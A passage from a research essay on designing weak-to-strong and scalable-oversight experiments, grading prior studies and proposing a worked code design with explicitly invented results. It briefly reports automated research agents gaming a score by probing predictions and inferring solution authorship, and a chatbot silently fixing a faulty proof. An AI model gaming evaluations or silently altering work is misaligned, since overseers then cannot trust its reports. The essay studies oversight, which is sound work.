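| Transcendent Diffusion Guidance | 8.27 | 62% | 48% |

The researchers invented the last method to demonstrate the problem. It randomly deletes parts of the prompt to produce a worse estimate, much as other methods weaken the model. Its apparent advantage disappears once the strengths match. The bias can also hide progress, as with another of the eight methods, which reduces oversaturated colours but won only 20% of the original comparisons.

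Z-Sampling is the most relevant case because Bai and colleagues describe it as a special case of their method, with strong guidance as the strong model and weak guidance as the weak one. It still beat ordinary guidance after the correction, but by less. Bai and colleagues got their highest win rate, also 90% on HPS v2, by combining this difference in guidance with a difference between two models, so part of it probably reflects the same bias. When they used only the difference between models, the win rate was 76%. That result is less suspect because they set the guidance strengths equal during the round trip, but *Guidance Matters* did not check it.

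The evaluation of segmented guidance used a later version of HPS v2, which scores preference, and a separate aesthetic score. On one set of prompts, segmented guidance raised the preference score only slightly over ordinary guidance, from 29.20 to 29.74, and the aesthetic score from 5.28 to 5.72. The aesthetic gain is more convincing because *Guidance Matters* found that an aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, did not favour strong guidance the way preference scores did.

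These are problems with measuring image quality, and they would matter even if nobody had used the term "weak-to-strong". Neither image paper claims to study oversight. Bai and colleagues cite Burns and colleagues only as related work on training, and the segmented guidance paper does not cite Burns and colleagues at all. Some papers use the term with a different meaning. For example, *Weak Supervision Dynamic KL-Weighted Diffusion Models Guided by Large Language Models* (Perry, Sanders and Scott, 2025) uses "weak to strong" for gradually increasing a language model's influence on an image generator.

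In the table, "Does not apply" means the weak model doesn't play the role the check examines. The leakage and error verdicts for text are partial for the same reasons as in the papers with trained students.

| Experiment | Role of the weak model | Claim about oversight | Improvement | Information source | Leakage | Errors | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on summaries, Zhou and colleagues | Supervisor: chooses continuations | Weak-to-strong generalization only | Pass where the large model started ahead | Pass | Partial | Partial | Partial |
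| Search on instructions, Zhou and colleagues | Supervisor: chooses continuations | Weak-to-strong generalization only | Probable pass, no ceiling | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Drafted openings, Song and colleagues | Supervisor: writes the opening | None | Not shown against the small model | Fail | Partial | Partial | Does not apply |
| Round trip, Bai and colleagues | Contrast | None | Better samples, partly from stronger guidance in some tests | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
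| Segmented guidance, *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* | Contrast, sometimes the same model without its prompt | None | Better samples, mainly by the aesthetic score | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

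## Designing an experiment when the criteria conflict

Better planning could have fixed only some of the failures in the experiments graded above, because improving an experiment on one check can make it worse on another. For example, if nobody can judge an output, it is hard to see how anyone could score it. Which weakness to accept depends mostly on the claim the experimenter wants to make.

### Ground truth for tasks beyond people

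In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the speaker asks for real-world test tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate directly but still have some kind of ground truth. Difficulty and ground truth are hard to combine. Sandwiching gets its ground truth from specialists, as in Bowman and colleagues' design, so it only covers tasks that some people can already judge.

An experimenter could instead choose a truly superhuman task and do without ground truth, but Canavan and colleagues explain why this is dangerous. If developers used an unsupervised method to detect AIs that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, they would have no correct answers to test it against, and they might not learn that the method was inadequate until it failed catastrophically. It seems better to keep the ground truth and look for unusual sources of it.

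Jiaxin Wen, first author of the study with automated researchers, has argued in an online discussion that some superhuman tasks allow this, such as predicting research results and predicting subtext. A forecast of an experiment's result can be checked by running the experiment, so nobody has to judge whether the forecast is wise.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also by Wen et al., includes a real case of people failing to supervise a model that exceeds them, though the task is narrow and has only two possible answers. The task is to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the correct answers are known. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. A model trained on its own labels reached 80%, as high as when it was trained on correct labels. Prompting the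 model with 48 pairs that people had labelled, with only 53.8% accuracy, left much of that ability unused.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics offers harder tasks with ground truth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, which settled a question open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check, so a program could verify a result that no person had managed to prove.

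An experimenter could have the student write formal proofs of a fixed set of theorems in Lean, and have a weak model compare the attempts without running Lean. The student would train on those comparisons, and the experimenter would then use Lean to count how many of its new proofs are valid. Most of the theorems would have to be ones that people have already proved, because a test needs hundreds of problems and a model can solve few of the famous open ones.

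Lean checks only the formal proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean proofs in OpenAI's release. One lemma in the written proof controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean results use five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But if the student writes its proofs in ordinary language, a valid Lean translation doesn't show that its original argument was valid.

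The simplest solution is to have the student write in Lean and have people check each theorem's formal statement beforehand. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead pairs each step of a written proof with a formal step, and labels the written step by whether Lean accepts the formal one. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs, but a label can be wrong if the two steps don't match. Failure to find a proof is also weak evidence of an error, because the translation may have changed the problem or the search may have run out of time (*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, 2026). An experimenter should record such cases as undecided, not as wrong.

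A more basic limitation is that a theorem comes with an exact definition of success, whereas people who ask an AI for a safe power plant or a good research plan can't write one down. Experiments with proofs can test whether weak supervision elicits correct reasoning, but they leave out much of the difficulty of conveying what people want.

### Similar difficulty in another domain

Success on checkable tasks matters for oversight only if it carries over to tasks that people can't check. Ansh gives a reason for optimism. The usual plan is to supervise a model on easy problems, or with unreliable labels on hard ones, and hope that it generalizes to greater difficulty. Ansh would rather supervise it well in a hard domain that people can check, such as cryptography, and rely on it to generalize to alignment research. The model would then have to generalize to a new domain, but not to greater difficulty.

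Ansh's intuition is that generalizing to a new field is easier than generalizing to greater difficulty. Ansh expects this to hold for neighbouring fields but calls it "far from guaranteed". Going from cryptography to another part of computer science seems manageable, but going from cryptography to population ethics would probably be harder than a change in difficulty. Ansh also expects that people will eventually need generalization to greater difficulty, though perhaps only after AI has transformed the world.

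The evidence on moving between domains is mixed. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking the final answers. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming. On a test of open-ended conversation, it rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. The same model trained on chat prompts, with a reward model scoring its responses, reached 61.2%. Mathematics therefore delivered about 45% of the gain available from training on conversation itself:

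$$\frac{29.9 - 4.3}{61.2 - 4.3} = 0.45$$

A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored about the same, at 30.3%, so a lack of data doesn't seem to explain the shortfall. Transfer from uncheckable tasks to checkable ones was almost complete, with the chat-trained model solving 79.2% of one set of mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for the model trained on mathematics. Oversight depends on transfer from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, which worked less well.

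Transfer also depends on the pair of domains. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), nine of twelve transfers between checkable domains improved on the base model, but training on database queries did not help with mathematics. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is more awkward for Ansh. Most training methods improved Qwen models on planning problems harder than those they had trained on, but transfer to a different representation of the same procedures was close to zero or negative. One might expect a new representation to be a smaller change than a new domain. Kordi and colleagues also found that generalization to harder problems weakens as the difficulty gap grows.

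I would not assume that generalizing to harder problems is easier than generalizing to a new domain, or the reverse. An experiment can measure both by training the student on one domain, then testing it on harder problems in that domain and on problems in another domain that are as hard as the training problems. To match the difficulty, the experimenter could choose problems from the two domains that the student solves equally often before this training.

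### Leakage and the knowledge to be elicited

Meeting even the narrower leakage criterion can leave a model too weak. Levine and colleagues' model, trained on pre-1931 text, could write only trivial programs. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, with the same architecture and amount of compute.

An experimenter could run the same weak-to-strong experiment on both models. If supervision recovers a similar share of the available improvement in each, leakage probably isn't responsible for the result. The comparison is imperfect because the older text contains many transcription errors and covers different subjects.

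The leakage is worth removing when the claim is about abilities that nobody demonstrated in the data. To compare two training methods, I would instead use a capable modern student, because a weak one may have so little ability to elicit that both methods appear to fail. I would then estimate the leakage and limit the conclusion to what the estimate supports.

### A wide gap or a supervisor that can follow instructions

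People are far less capable than a superhuman model, but they can still follow instructions. Ansh points out that it was hard to reproduce both conditions at once with small models, because a supervisor able to take part in scalable oversight would have been too close in ability to the student. Ansh therefore recommended studying scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training in somewhat different settings for the time being.

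Better models have eased this conflict, because small models now follow instructions much better and the strongest students are far more capable. A wide gap between supervisor and student is still more informative when the supervisor only assigns labels, but the experimenter should accept a narrower gap when the supervisor has to use critiques. The experimenter can also give the supervisor an easier job than judging whole answers, such as writing critiques, as in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*.

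Training time also affects the choice of models. Wen and colleagues chose a pair with a substantial gap in performance, a supervisor that was better than chance, and training runs of under two hours. But ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with models this small, though they might have worked with larger ones. Choosing a pair that trains quickly can therefore make some methods look worse than they are.

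### Human supervisors

Human supervisors make human mistakes and can follow instructions, so using them solves two problems. But they are slow, and an experimenter may need to repeat the labelling for every new method.

Suppose a method needs 12,000 comparisons of programs, and a person needs ten minutes for each. That is 2,000 hours, or $80,000 at $40 an hour. Having three people each judge the same 300 pairs would take 150 hours and cost $6,000. Those 300 pairs are too few to train a student, but researchers can use them to check whether the small model makes the same mistakes as people.

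A sensible compromise is to develop methods with a small model, use the human sample to check its errors, and pay for full human supervision only to confirm the most promising result. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, small models correctly predicted which method would work better with people, which is some reason to trust this order. But if the claim is about human supervision specifically, the final confirmation is necessary.

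### A worked design for code

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a weak model's comparisons can improve a strong model's programs on problems where the weak model can't tell good programs from bad. The numbers below are invented.

**Models and task.** The supervisor is an instruction-tuned model with 1 billion parameters. The student is a base model with 32 billion parameters and public pretraining data. The student writes Python functions for text-processing and graph-algorithm problems. A program counts as correct if it passes every hidden test. Neither model can see the tests or run code.

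**Training.** The student writes four programs for each training problem. The supervisor picks one through a knockout of three comparisons, and the student is then fine-tuned on the winners. The ceiling model trains the same way, except that the hidden tests determine the winners. Having the student write all the programs removes a shortcut that Wen and colleagues found, in which their agents worked out which model had written each solution and which models were usually right.

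**Data.** Half the problems in each split come from each topic.

| Split | Problems | Use of the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor training | 2,000 | Provide correct labels for the supervisor |
| Student training | 4,000 | None, except for the ceiling model |
| Deciding when to stop | 400 | None; the supervisor's comparisons decide |
| Measuring the supervisor's judgment | 2,000 | Show which of two programs is correct |
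| Final test | 2,600 | Score every model once |

The final problems should be newly written, with different people writing their tests. Scoring should happen only once, because Wen and colleagues' agents recovered correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

**Controls.** In one control, the winners are chosen at random. In the other, the student chooses them itself, using the same instructions as the supervisor. The second is important because the student can easily infer that people want working code. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that its method, which uses no labels, did no better than chance when the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, a rule the model could not infer. The experimenter could add a similar unstated rule, such as how functions should handle invalid input, to test whether the supervisor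 can convey it.

**Sample size.** The main comparison is between two models on the same problems. Let *d* be the share of problems that exactly one of them solves, and *m* the margin of error at 95% confidence. The number of problems needed is about

$$n = d\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

If a pilot gives *d* = 0.3, a margin of 3 percentage points requires 0.3 × (1.96/0.03)², or about 1,280 problems per topic, so the experiment uses 1,300. A margin of 5 points would require about 460. Each trained model's score is the average of five training runs. If scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin for comparing two trained models widens to about 3.5 points.

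The following results are invented. The supervisor picks the correct program 82% of the time on text processing and 51% on graph algorithms. The table gives the percentage of final problems solved.

| Model | Text processing | Graph algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 30 | 12 |
| Starting student | 52 | 35 |
| Student, random winners | 53 | 36 |
| Student, its own winners | 57 | 40 |
| Student, supervisor's winners | 66 | 42 |
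| Ceiling | 72 | 55 |
| PGR | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| SGR | 0.70 | 0.35 |

On text processing, the supervisor's choices beat the student's own by 9 points, so the supervision helped. But the supervisor could judge those programs, as in ordinary RLHF. On graph algorithms, the student gained 7 points, for a PGR of 0.70, but it gained 5 points when choosing for itself. The remaining 2 points are within the margin of error.

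The experimenter could conclude that this supervisor improved the student's programs where it could judge them, and that the experiment found no clear benefit where it couldn't. If the student had solved 48% of the graph problems, 8 points more than with its own choices, the results would support the claim that the student can generalize beyond what the supervisor can judge. That conclusion would apply to one pair of models and to a kind of programming demonstrated in the pretraining data, and it would not establish that people could supervise a superhuman programmer.

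### A reporting template

A single verdict of valid or invalid would hide most of this. The template below gives each check a measurement and a grade from 0 to 3:

- 0: nobody measured it
- 1: the evidence counts against the analogy
- 2: the evidence is inconclusive
- 3: the evidence supports the analogy

The last two columns apply it to the invented graph results, under two assumptions. The first is that a search of the pretraining data found expert graph programs but no solutions to any of the 200 sampled test problems. The second is that three people judged 300 pairs of graph programs, and their majority verdict was wrong on 126.

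| Check | What to report | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion and whom the supervisor represents, written down in advance | People who can't judge graph programs, with a student that isn't scheming | 3 |
| Improvement | Gain over the starting student, with its margin, plus PGR and SGR | 7 ± 3.5 points; 0.70 and 0.35 | 3 |
| Information source | Gain over the best control without the supervisor | 2 ± 3.5 points | 2 |
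| Leakage | Best performance in the pretraining data, and matches for test problems | Above the ceiling; 0 of 200 | 1 |
| Errors | How often the supervisor is wrong where people are wrong, and overall | 55 ± 9%, against 49% overall | 2 |
| Judging | The supervisor's accuracy, and the student's gain where that is near chance | 51%; 7 ± 3.5 points | 3 |

Readers should not add up the grades. In this example, the student clearly improved on problems the supervisor couldn't judge, but we learn little about weak supervision from that if the student could have done almost as well without it.
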